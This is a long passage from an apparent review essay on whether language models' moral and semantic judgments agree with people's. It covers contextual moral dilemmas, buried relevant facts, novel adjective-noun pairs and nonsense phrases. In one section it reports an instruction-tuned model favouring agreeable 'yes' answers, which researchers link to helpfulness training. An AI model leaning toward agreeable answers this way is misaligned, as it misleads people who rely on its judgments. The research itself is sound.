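| Model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

On a benchmark that contains only the first version, Model A scores perfectly and Model B scores poorly. But a psychologist who wants to know how much kinship matters to people would get the right answer only from Model B. Most moral benchmarks measure only whether a model gives the same verdicts as people, which is separate from whether its verdicts change in the same way when the case changes.

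### Three added circumstances

Sauter and Schirmer built a dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, to measure the second. They began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an earlier collection, MoralChoice, in which every dilemma offers two actions and tests a common moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They kept the dilemmas for which annotators had agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. GPT-4o then drafted up to three variations of each, and the researchers checked the drafts by hand. The final set has 302 base dilemmas. Of these, 269 have a version that states the benefits of breaking the rule, 138 have one that describes someone's suffering vividly, 178 have one that puts a relative or friend at stake, and 108 have all three. One dilemma about a kidnapping runs as follows:

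| Version | Situation |
|---|---|
| Base | A gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader |
| Stated benefits | Adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Vivid suffering | Adds the hostages' screams and pleas, heard on a recording |
| Family member | The hostages are "your family" |

The contextual preference shift is the probability of breaking the rule with the added circumstance minus the probability without it. To estimate these probabilities, Sauter and Schirmer asked each model about each version 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the two options and ten repetitions of each combination. Suppose a model chooses to kill the gang's leader in 12 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 21 of 60 when they are family. The probabilities are 0.20 and 0.35, so the shift is +0.15. For a group of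 people, the share who choose to break the rule replaces the probability.

These variations are a less demanding test than the edits in the rewording dispute, because most are easy to understand and all leave the original dilemma in place.

### How far models and people moved

The 22 models ranged from Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. On the base dilemmas, 19 of them usually followed the rule. Nearly all the models became more likely to break it when a circumstance was added, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict on the base dilemmas shifted about as much as lenient ones.

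Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma and was told to answer by gut feeling. They chose to break the rule 57% of the time in the base versions and 69% of the time when a family member or friend was at stake, a shift of 0.122. The models' averages below come from the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations.

| | Stated benefits | Vivid suffering | Family member or friend |
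|---|---|---|---|
| People (20 dilemmas) | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Average of 22 models (108 dilemmas) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

People changed their judgments most in response to relationships and least in response to stated benefits, while most models did the reverse. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond to a justification when the text spells it out, whereas people respond intuitively to suffering and kinship. The instruction to answer by gut feeling may have contributed, since it discourages people from weighing consequences. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for two of them, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, mostly made little difference.

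The two rows describe different sets of dilemmas, which could matter because the models' shifts vary a good deal with the rule at stake. But for each of the four rules the survey covered, the models' average shift was smallest when a family member or friend was involved, so the order of the models' shifts is fairly secure. The order of the human shifts is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.13 for stated benefits and from 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships, and a second survey could easily reverse them.

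Models and people differ more on some individual dilemmas than they do on average. In one, the rule-breaking choice is to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Stating the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's choices moderately, but it took some models from never choosing the ban to always choosing it, a shift of 1.0. Mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety had the same effect on some GPT-4 and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, a description of the patient's agony changed people's choices but not those of most models. The same happened when a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' failure to respond to safety training in the assisted-death dilemmas, and to training that rewards following instructions in the soldier's case. Both explanations are plausible, though the study doesn't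 test either.

### Does agreement on verdicts predict agreement on shifts?

To compare base verdicts, Sauter and Schirmer sorted each dilemma into one of three categories (mostly break the rule, mostly keep it, or divided) and counted how often the model's category matched people's. To compare shifts, they computed the rank correlation between the model's shifts and people's across the 20 dilemmas. A high correlation means the circumstances that shifted people's verdicts most in a particular dilemma also shifted the model's most there.

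| Model | Base agreement | Base error | Benefits | Suffering | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.273 | .395 | .497 | .281 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.257 | .524 | .608 | .181 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.256 | .168 | −.006 | −.235 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.412 | .058 | .108 | .026 |

The last three columns give the correlations between each model's shifts and people's. GPT-4o-mini had the highest base agreement of all 22 models, placing 13 of the 20 dilemmas in the same category as people. OpenHermes, a small open model, did so for only 7, yet its shifts matched people's at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's for two of the three circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model aligned with people on the base dilemmas does not necessarily respond to context as they do.

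This comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on the measure of base agreement. The base error in the table is the mean absolute error between a model's probability of breaking the rule and the share of people who would break it. By this measure, OpenHermes was slightly closer to people than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini tends to be nearly certain, so its answer may fall in the right category but still be far from a human split of, say, 65 to 35. OpenHermes gives probabilities nearer the middle, which are often in the wrong category but seldom far from the human share.

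OpenHermes and Mistral-7B-Instruct are a better pair to compare. They share a pretrained model but differ in their later training. Their base agreement is identical and their base errors are almost the same, so the base dilemmas would give a user no reason to prefer one over the other. But OpenHermes tracked people's shifts better for all three circumstances, and by a wide margin for vivid suffering, which would be a hidden divergence if the difference is real.

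However, models that agreed more with people on the base dilemmas did tend to match their shifts somewhat better, with many exceptions. Across all 22 models, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about .42 for stated benefits, .47 for vivid suffering and .34 for relationships. These estimates are rough because several of the models are closely related and hardly count as independent cases.

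### What 20 dilemmas can show

With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about .45 to be distinguishable from zero, and only 6 of the study's 66 correlations (22 models, three circumstances) do. The highest, OpenHermes's .608, has a 95% interval of roughly .2 to .8, which includes GPT-4o-mini's .497. With 66 correlations to pick from, some of the highest will also be high partly by luck.

The human shifts are noisy too. About 33 people judged each version of a dilemma, and a different 33 or so judged the version it is compared with, so chance alone would typically throw off the measured shift for a single dilemma by around 0.1. The published effect sizes imply that the shifts varied across dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.11 for stated benefits, 0.15 for vivid suffering and 0.16 for relationships. Most of the variation for stated benefits may therefore be noise, which would leave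 models almost nothing to match. For the other two circumstances, noise would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of very roughly .7. The average correlation over the 22 models was only .13 for vivid suffering and .18 for relationships, so survey noise can't explain the whole shortfall, but it does make the ranking of individual models unreliable.

A larger survey would settle much of this at modest cost. This survey establishes that people as a group respond to all three circumstances, but it gives only weak evidence about which models respond where people do. Its respondents were also mostly young and European (71% under 35, 86% from European cultural backgrounds), and cultures may well differ on obligations to family.

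GPT-4o helped draft the variations, so they may express each circumstance in phrases that language models respond to readily, which could inflate the models' shifts relative to people's. Some variations also change more than they should. In the kidnapping dilemma, the "further crimes" are a new consequence rather than a clearer statement of an old one, and the version with the screams mentions a recording that the base version doesn't. Finally, all three circumstances favour breaking the rule, so a model that became more permissive whenever a dilemma got longer would look sensitive to context. Length can't explain the results for relationships, where the text grows by only a word or two on average. Ruling it out for the other two circumstances would have required a fourth version with an irrelevant addition, which Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge they did not test.

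### A good act and a bad one by the same person

An added circumstance can also be a second act by the person being judged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models which of two people was morally better, describing each person first by one act and then by two. They treated the choices as wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, for 229 single acts and 160 pairs of acts.

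The sum of the two single acts' ratings explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of the pairs. A model's judgements of familiar parts therefore predict most, but not all, of its judgements of their combinations. Someone with one extremely good act and one minor wrong had an average rating 35 points higher than someone with two minor good acts, even though the sums of the single-act ratings were nearly equal. All ten models showed this preference for the extreme act. The gap is small, since it means the higher-rated person is chosen about 55% of the time.

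Zhang and colleagues then gave 25 people five of these comparisons. The people were divided, but all ten models' ratings favoured the same person in each comparison. A researcher who used a panel of different models to stand in for a varied group of people would have missed this disagreement. Five comparisons and 25 people are too few to estimate how large the difference is in general.

### Relevant facts buried in detail

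In real situations, people usually have to work out for themselves which facts are morally important. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that much of this is already done in standard vignettes, which leave out irrelevant detail, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and end with an explicit choice. They ran two experiments to test how models perform without that help.

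In the first, they gave 12 vignettes from published collections to six models and a group of lay people. For each vignette, respondents listed up to five morally relevant features, weighted them by importance, gave a reason for each, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. A separate group of 590 raters then read pairs of answers to the same vignette and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

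The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise comparisons into one score per competitor. If two competitors have scores β_i and β_j, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^−(β_i − β_j)).

Kilov and colleagues set the lay people's score at 0, so a model scoring 0.33 would beat a lay answer about 58% of the time, and one scoring −0.35 would do so about 41% of the time.

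No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks in this experiment. For the second, the team wrote 12 new vignettes and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one of them, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a home to see whether it would suit a cat. The text mentions the recent rain, a passing train and the volunteer's height. It also mentions that the family's three children are thin and wear clothes with holes in them. These are the results for picking out the relevant features:

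| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighting the features (−0.34 and −0.17). No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models therefore fell short mainly in noticing what mattered, and less in reasoning about it afterwards.

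These scores measure how good the answers seemed to raters, not whether the models reached the same verdicts as people. A model could overlook the children and still recommend what most people would, or list every relevant fact and recommend something else. The experiments are only indirect evidence about benchmark agreement. A model that misses a buried fact will tend to judge as if the fact were absent, and a benchmark in which every important fact is prominent can't detect this error.

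The human answers were also better than typical ones. Several lay people answered each vignette, and the researchers selected the response with the best substance and most persuasive justifications, whereas they used each model's first response. This favoured the people in both experiments, so it can't by itself explain why the models' relative position fell. But the second experiment had a new group of lay respondents, and if their best answers happened to be stronger, every model's score would drop. The second experiment also added professional philosophers, who did no better than the selected lay answers. Those lay answers may have been very good, or the raters may not have rewarded expertise.

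The raters often disagreed. On average, 72% of those who saw a pair of answers chose the more popular one in the first experiment, and 73% did in the second. With only about nine to twelve raters per pair, random choices would produce an average majority of 61% to 64%, so the raters agreed modestly more than they would have by chance.

More importantly, other things changed besides the irrelevant detail. The new vignettes described different situations, the models couldn't have seen them in training, and most of the raters now came from the United Kingdom instead of North America. Any of these changes might have contributed to the drop. To isolate the effect of the detail, one would have to present the same vignette with and without it.

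### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The same group did this a year later with newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-5.4 to write the vignettes for MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 cases. They then added irrelevant details to the vignettes, or put an unrelated emotional story or an old chat conversation before them. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions.

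The researchers used a separate language model to convert each feature into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two sets of features were. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the eight models, compared with a baseline of 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated vignettes. The additions often changed how many features a model named, but the features stayed much the same. Kilov and colleagues see this as reason for more optimism than their earlier experiments suggested.

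This study is good evidence that current models are hard to distract, but it doesn't test the earlier gap, because no people took part. The vignettes are also easier in the respect that mattered most before. In the printed example, a woman wants to replace a family caregiving ritual with a paid agency. The noisy version adds ticking clocks and creaking chairs but keeps a final sentence stating exactly which obligations conflict, so nothing is hidden as the children's condition is in the cat-rescue vignette.

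The similarity score could also miss a serious omission. Suppose a model names ten features in the clean version but omits the decisive one in the noisy version. If the other nine still have matches at 0.87 and the omitted feature's closest match scores 0.60, the average falls only to 0.84, well within the range the study counts as stable. The researchers concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes, and that a model giving the same generic list every time would score perfectly.

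*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes a related case for optimism. Lazar also worked on both studies by Kilov's group. Philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and even the three frontier models tested covered only 68% to 72% of them in free-form answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own checklists, these covered 84% to 89%. They infer that the models knew most of the considerations but hadn't been asked for all of them. However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 81% on the same test, and Mistral 7B reached 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since such different models score alike, the test may mostly reward long lists of standard considerations, and it doesn't involve irrelevant detail.

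Results on choices are less reassuring than results on lists of features. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as a pleasant picnic or an encounter with a foul-smelling stranger, before dilemmas from MoralChoice, the collection that Sauter and Schirmer adapted. In the ambiguous dilemmas, the stories shifted the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points across the four models, counting shifts in either direction. That is at least as large as the typical effect of a relevant circumstance in Contextual MoralChoice, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because Sauter and Schirmer let upward and downward shifts cancel out.

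Three of Shaw's four models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and the fourth was GPT-4.1. All had to choose an action at once, whereas the MORPH-1K models could reason at length. Better models or more time to reason might therefore explain why the later study found so much more stability, even though it reused the same emotional stories. The two results are also compatible without either explanation, since a model may name the same considerations every time but weigh them differently after reading one of the stories. Shaw and colleagues did not test people on the same material, and psychologists disagree about how much such incidental influences sway human moral judgement.

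The direct test would repeat the second experiment from 2025 with current models, unselected human answers and two versions of each vignette. None of these follow-ups does that, so we don't yet know whether newer models notice buried moral facts as well as people do.

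## Word pairs that people have never seen

Editing a moral scenario usually changes several things at once, and researchers can rarely tell which parts of it appeared in a model's training data. Two-word phrases are easier to control, because a researcher can search a large collection of text and confirm that a phrase never occurs there even though both of its words are common. Such phrases are easy to find. In a 385-million-word corpus of American English, the thousand most common adjectives and the thousand most common nouns could form a million pairs, but Sathe, Fedorenko and Zaslavsky found in *Language use is only sparsely compositional* (2024) that about two thirds of them never occur.

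Studies of word pairs that people have never seen provide the clearest evidence that a model's agreement with people can extend to unfamiliar combinations. There is good evidence that models can agree with people about what a sensible new phrase implies, but much weaker evidence that they can agree about whether a new phrase makes sense.

### "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?"

Linguists call an adjective subsective if the thing it describes still belongs to the noun's category, as a yellow flower does, and privative if it doesn't, as with a counterfeit dollar bill. The adjective alone rarely determines which it is. Most people accept that a fake watch is a watch, presumably because it still tells the time. A fake crowd might count as a crowd if a film director has hired actors to stand in a square, but probably not if the crew has painted some dummies. To judge whether the noun still applies,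 a person has to know what the adjective changes, which properties the noun requires, and what situation the speaker has in mind.

Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim collected human answers to this kind of question for 798 adjective-noun pairs. They combined 102 nouns with six typically privative adjectives (artificial, counterfeit, fake, false, former, knockoff) and six typically subsective ones (homemade, illegal, multicolored, tiny, unimportant, useful), and left out combinations that made no sense. Twelve people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

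Of the 798 pairs, 180, such as "counterfeit scarf" and "fake reef", never occur in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. People disagreed about these pairs no more than about common ones. Developers trained the newer models on far more text than C4 contains, and that text may include a few of the 180 pairs, but they must still be far rarer in it than "fake watch".

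### When a short passage settles the answer

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, put the same questions to open-weight models from Meta (Llama 2 and Llama 3), Mistral (Mixtral) and Alibaba (Qwen 2). They began with 28 pairs for which they had written two passages of about 50 words each, one implying that the answer is no and the other that it is yes. For "fake concert", in the passage implying no, a band invents a loss-making concert for its tax return. In the passage implying yes, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a real band, which the guests enjoy.

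The researchers first gave each model five rated examples. The model's answer was whichever of the five possible ratings it assigned the highest probability. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the intended side of "unsure". The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Models labeled "Instruct" or "Chat" had further training to follow instructions.

| | Passage implies no | Passage implies yes | Common pairs | Unseen pairs | All |
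|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 81 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 | 75 | 85 | 83 | 84 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 68 | 93 | 80 | 83 | 80 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 61 | 93 | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 79 | 68 | 80 | 75 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 29 | 96 | 60 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 50 | 68 | 70 | 42 | 59 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

People chose the intended side 79% of the time, which reflects how firmly the passages settled the question. The largest models did about as well as people, and only Llama 2 70B Chat did clearly worse on unseen pairs than on common ones. Ross and colleagues attribute this to its frequent "unsure" answers, which always counted as wrong.

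People did almost equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no, but Llama 3 70B Instruct was right 93% of the time when it was yes and only 61% when it was no, a difference not visible in the overall scores. The version without instruction training had the opposite tendency. Ross and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful may make it favour agreeable answers.

The comparison between common and unseen pairs also rests on little data, because only six of the 28 pairs were unseen. With two passages each, those six pairs give 12 questions, so one answer changes the score on unseen pairs by about eight percentage points. The full set of 798 pairs, which people rated without any passage, provides better evidence.

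### Three ways to compare a model with a range of answers

Without a passage, there is often no single right answer. One person hears "fake crowd" and imagines actors while another imagines dummies, so their ratings differ. Ross and colleagues therefore compared each model with the distribution of human ratings in three ways.

The simplest method was to take one rating from the model and accept it if it was within one standard deviation of the human average, after rounding the ends of that range to whole ratings. This is lenient when people disagree. If the average is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, the range runs from 1.8 to 4.6, which rounds to 2 and 5, so four of the five possible ratings pass.

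To see how lenient the pass criterion was, the researchers scored a rule that assigns "definitely yes" to every subsective adjective and "unsure" to every privative one, whatever the noun. This rule passed on 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 89.2% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, 94.4% for Qwen 2 and 93.3% for people's own ratings. A model could therefore score around 90% by knowing only each adjective's type.

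The method is more useful for comparing common pairs with unseen ones.

| | Common pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.939 | 0.933 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.892 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.803 | 0.756 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.824 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.706 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.394 | 0.267 |

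Qwen 2 and both Llama 3 models behaved similarly on unseen and common pairs, but the Llama 2 chat models scored 10 to 19 points lower on the unseen pairs. With 180 such pairs, chance is unlikely to produce gaps of that size. A different mix of adjective types among the unseen pairs probably doesn't explain the gaps either, since the 13B model did better with subsective adjectives and the 7B model with privative ones, yet both did worse on unseen pairs. The study suggests that models from 2024 handled new pairs as well as familiar ones but the previous generation did not always do so, whereas Ross and colleagues conclude that all the models, even the smaller ones, behave similarly on both.

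The next method used the probabilities that a model gave to all five answers. Ross and colleagues measured how far these were from the shares of people who chose each answer, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p_i is the share of people who gave answer i and q_i is the model's probability for it, let m_i be the average of the two. The divergence is then

½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i).

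The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Suppose half the raters say "definitely yes" and half say "definitely not". A model that gives those answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has a divergence of 0.05. A model that is certain of "definitely yes" has a divergence of 0.31.

| | All | Subsective adjectives | Privative adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
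| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Equal probability for all five answers | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Rule that ignores the noun | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

On this stricter measure, the rule that ignores the noun did badly and the large models did much better. Most of their advantage came from subsective adjectives, where nearly everyone says "definitely yes". For privative adjectives, Llama 3 70B Instruct did worse than treating all five answers as equally likely. The version without instruction training did better on privative adjectives (0.16) and worse on subsective ones (0.21), probably because instruction training makes a model more certain of one answer, which improves its score where people agree and lowers it where they don't.

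Ross and colleagues counted a pair as matched if its divergence was below 0.25. By that standard, the best model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, matched people on 75.3% of the pairs. The cutoff is generous, because a pair would still count as matched, with a divergence of 0.21, if people split evenly between two answers and the model gave one of them a probability of 0.95. The model also did worse on pairs with a privative adjective, which make up about half the total. The published counts imply that it matched at most about 70% of those.

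The divergence measure is too harsh in one respect, because it ignores the order of the answers. When asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, people tended towards "probably yes" and most of the models answered "definitely yes". The divergence penalizes that single step as much as a jump from one end of the scale to the other. The earth mover's distance, used for the moral scenarios, would penalize the single step less.

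The researchers also point out that it is unclear why one model's probabilities should resemble the frequencies of answers in a population. People's answers vary partly because they imagine different things. To reproduce this variation, the third method had Llama 3 70B Instruct write 12 short stories about each pair and answer the question once for each story. For "fake crowd", one story described hired fans outside a game shop, which the model accepted as a crowd, and another described mannequins in winter coats at a Christmas market, which it did not.

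This took about 400 hours of processor time and gave a worse fit overall, with an average divergence of 0.24 and matches on 61.4% of the pairs. The stories were sometimes too similar or used a word in a different sense. All 12 stories about a fake concert followed nearly the same plot. Most of those about a "useful heart" were about metaphorical hearts, such as the heart of a community, and a "counterfeit attack" was treated as an attack by people using counterfeit websites.

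### Homemade cats

The models' failures had little to do with how often a pair occurs. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, Ross and colleagues used regression to predict the divergence between the model's ratings and the human ratings from several features of each pair. The divergence rose by 0.14 for each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the human ratings. Being unseen rather than common added only 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

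The models had trouble when people disagreed with each other and when an adjective had an unusual effect on its noun. Homemade bread is bread, and the same is true of nearly all homemade things, but a homemade cat is probably made of wool or cardboard. People's ratings of whether it is a cat were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes". Every model except Qwen 2 mostly answered "definitely yes", and even Qwen 2 gave too little probability to the answers in between. Llama 3 70B Instruct's divergence from the human ratings was 1.00, the maximum. The models made similar errors on "homemade bus" and "illegal currency".

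Writing stories improved the model's answer about the cat. The stories described soft toys sewn from old T-shirts, which the model classified as probably not cats, and the divergence fell to 0.33. The model evidently contained the knowledge needed for a more human answer but did not use it when it answered directly. Writing stories did not improve its answer about the bus.

These failures matter more than they would seem to from their number. In a benchmark of new pairs chosen at random, most would be ordinary ones like "multicolored scarf", on which a model can succeed by knowing the adjective's usual effect. The informative pairs are those where the noun reverses that effect, just as the informative sentences in the opening example were those that had either harm or the word "steals" but not both.

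### Composition or analogy

People or models that have never seen the phrase "counterfeit scarf" might compose its meaning by working out what "counterfeit" does to the properties of a scarf. They might instead reason by analogy that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf, because a counterfeit purse is still a purse and a scarf is a similar accessory. Both methods give the same answer here, but they give different answers when the most similar familiar pairs are misleading. How far a model's agreement with people should extend therefore depends on which method it uses.

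Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tested the analogy account by building a program that works only by analogy. They stored the human ratings of the 279 common pairs in its memory. To predict the ratings for a new pair, the program searched for similar nouns and, in some versions, a similar adjective. It assembled these into pairs, kept up to five that were in memory, and combined their ratings. The researchers tried three measures of word similarity, two derived from text and one from a dictionary-like database. The choice of measure made little difference.

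On unseen pairs, the best version of the program had an average divergence of 0.25 from people, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Random variation among 12 raters would produce a divergence of about 0.05. The program did especially badly on "homemade money" (0.81), because nearly every "homemade" pair in its memory had the answer "yes". The program and Llama also tended to do badly on different pairs, and the program's errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's performance.

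The researchers then asked people to use analogies. They chose 96 pairs on which the original raters had mostly agreed, deliberately including some where analogies might mislead, and kept the answers of 143 participants. Participants first said whether they could think of a helpful analogy for each pair. They could 56% of the time, but nobody could for "fake impression". Some analogies were remote, such as homemade cookies for a homemade lake.

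Where people did find an analogy, their ratings differed from the original raters' by 0.16 on average. The largest shifts included "homemade money" and "homemade currency". People who reasoned freely had mostly denied that homemade money is money, but by analogy with homemade cookies, it would be. The harder it was to find an analogy for a pair, the more using one changed people's answers. Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy accounts for a large share of the judgements and that people must compose meanings for at least some of the rest.

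Each comparison involved only about seven analogy-based ratings on average, so noise accounts for part of the 0.16, and no single pair showed a statistically significant shift. Some of the analogies may also have depended on composition, since a participant who offers "wrong interpretation" as an analogy for "false impression" has probably already understood the phrase.

The case for composition in language models is weaker than the case for people. The analogy program had only 279 pairs, one with "knockoff" and none with "unimportant", whereas a language model is trained on many millions of phrases. A program with a larger memory might have done much better on the unseen pairs, and the experiment cannot show how much better. Ross and colleagues claim only that their results are an encouraging sign of composition in Llama 3 70B Instruct, not proof.

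The answer "definitely yes" for "homemade cat" suggests analogy rather than composition. An analogy with other homemade things would give that answer, and people made the same kind of error about homemade money when they were told to use analogies. A model could compose the meanings of some phrases and rely on the adjective's usual effect for others. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* found direct evidence of analogy in how an older model, GPT-J, forms words. GPT-J chose between the endings "-ity" and "-ness" for invented adjectives by analogy with words in its training data, and frequent words had more influence. Earlier research suggests that people instead rely on how many different words follow a pattern.

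### Whether the phrase makes sense at all

Ross and colleagues removed meaningless pairs beforehand, so a model that assigns a meaning to every phrase doesn't lose points for it on their test. The same model would do badly if it had to distinguish meaningful phrases from meaningless ones.

Sathe and colleagues tested this with about 10,000 adjective-noun pairs that do not occur in ordinary text. A thousand people each rated 200 pairs from 1 (doesn't make any sense) to 7 (makes perfect sense), without imagining a wider context in which the phrase would make sense. Most pairs scored low. "Married weapon" and "pregnant republic" averaged 1, while "lucky grandmother" averaged 7.

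The seven models ranged from GPT2-XL to versions of MPT-30B, and none had more than 30 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the words "How likely is this:" and the adjective, then recorded the probability that the noun would come next, rather than asking for a rating. No model's probabilities explained more than 10% of the variance in the human ratings, a correlation of about .32 at best.

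Noisy ratings cannot explain a result this poor. The published reliability figure, a correlation of .99 between two halves of the participants, overstates the reliability of the ratings because it appears to come from 30 items that everybody rated, 12 of them familiar phrases. But an earlier study had people choose which of two pairs made more sense, and its scores for the same pairs correlate at about .81 with the new ratings, so the noise ceiling must be at least that high.

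The probability measure is the weak point. The probability of "grandmother" after "lucky" is relative to every other noun that could follow, so it depends mostly on how often people use the phrase. Sathe and colleagues chose pairs that people hardly ever use, whether or not the pairs make sense. They acknowledge that the models may encode the human judgements in a form that these probabilities don't reveal, though they think this is unlikely.

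*Unpredictable But Expected (2026)* found that every model tested gave plausible sentences a higher probability than implausible ones that differed from them only slightly. The models were less consistent when a context made an odd sentence reasonable. Contexts with an unusual protagonist raised the odd sentence's probability more often than contexts with an unrealistic setting did.

Asking the models directly might not have helped much, since five of the seven had no instruction training. *Large language models have learned to use language (2025)* reports that the ability to judge meaningfulness separately from grammar seems to appear only after instruction fine-tuning, although a small dataset is enough. The study by Sathe and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about how a current chatbot would rate the same pairs.

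In *The Two Word Test*, Riccardi and Desai (2023) asked for ratings of noun pairs, such as "beach ball", because grammar gives no help in judging them. Psychologists had produced the nonsense pairs by reversing sensible ones, as in "ball beach", and 150 people had rated subsets of the phrases from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). Riccardi and Desai dropped the phrases with middling average ratings, which left 977 nonsense pairs and 761 meaningful ones.

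A model's rating counted as a failure if a person would have had less than a 5% chance of giving it, so a typical human rater should fail on roughly 5% of the pairs. GPT-4 failed on 23%, Google's Bard on 43% and GPT-3.5 on 49%. Disagreement among raters was not the cause, because GPT-4's failure rate stayed the same on the pairs that people agreed about most, and the other two models' rates rose.

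The models did better when they only had to answer "makes sense" or "nonsense". GPT-4 scored 81%, Bard 60% and GPT-3.5 59% when accuracy was averaged over the two kinds of pair, so that guessing would score 50%. On the pairs that people agreed about most, GPT-4 reached 90%. Part of its earlier difficulty was therefore with the numerical scale. People did not take this yes-or-no version, so the study does not establish how far 90% is below an individual person's accuracy.

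A 2024 version of the test added Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and all the models again did poorly at rating the phrases (University of South Carolina, *A penny for your bots*, 2024). Desai explained there that models see few examples of nonsense in training and "try to make sense of everything". His colleague Nicholas Riccardi gave the example of "meat kangaroo", which a model may accept because kangaroos have meat.

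The models may have understood the words and been generous because they judged whether a phrase could mean something, while people judged whether anyone uses it. Desai noted in the Sun Journal that a beach covered with balls could be called a "ball beach", and that the test has no objectively right answer. The difference still matters to someone who wants a substitute for human raters, and a test made up of sensible phrases would not reveal it. Clearer instructions might remove it, although giving the models extra examples helped only slightly.

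### What newer models score

All these models are old by current standards. The best of those that Ross and colleagues tested came out in 2024, and nobody appears to have published results for 2025 or 2026 models on any of the three sets of pairs. A fair test of newer models would need new pairs, because the human ratings from Ross's group and the Two Word Test are freely available online and may be in those models' training data.

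The closest evidence on nonsense comes from the dispute over reworded moral scenarios, where GPT-5 was far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at predicting which sentences people would find confusing. If that advantage carries over to phrases, GPT-5 should do much better on the Two Word Test than the 2023 models did. This inference is uncertain because "ball beach" is more unconventional than confusing.

SemanticQA's *Empirical findings*, a results page for a benchmark of phrase meaning, gives GPT-5 a score of 71.0% on multiple-choice questions about the meaning of noun compounds. Guessing would earn 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.4%, and the older, much smaller Llama 3 8B 45.6%. These figures measure accuracy against an answer key and come without a human score, so they don't show how closely the models agree with people.

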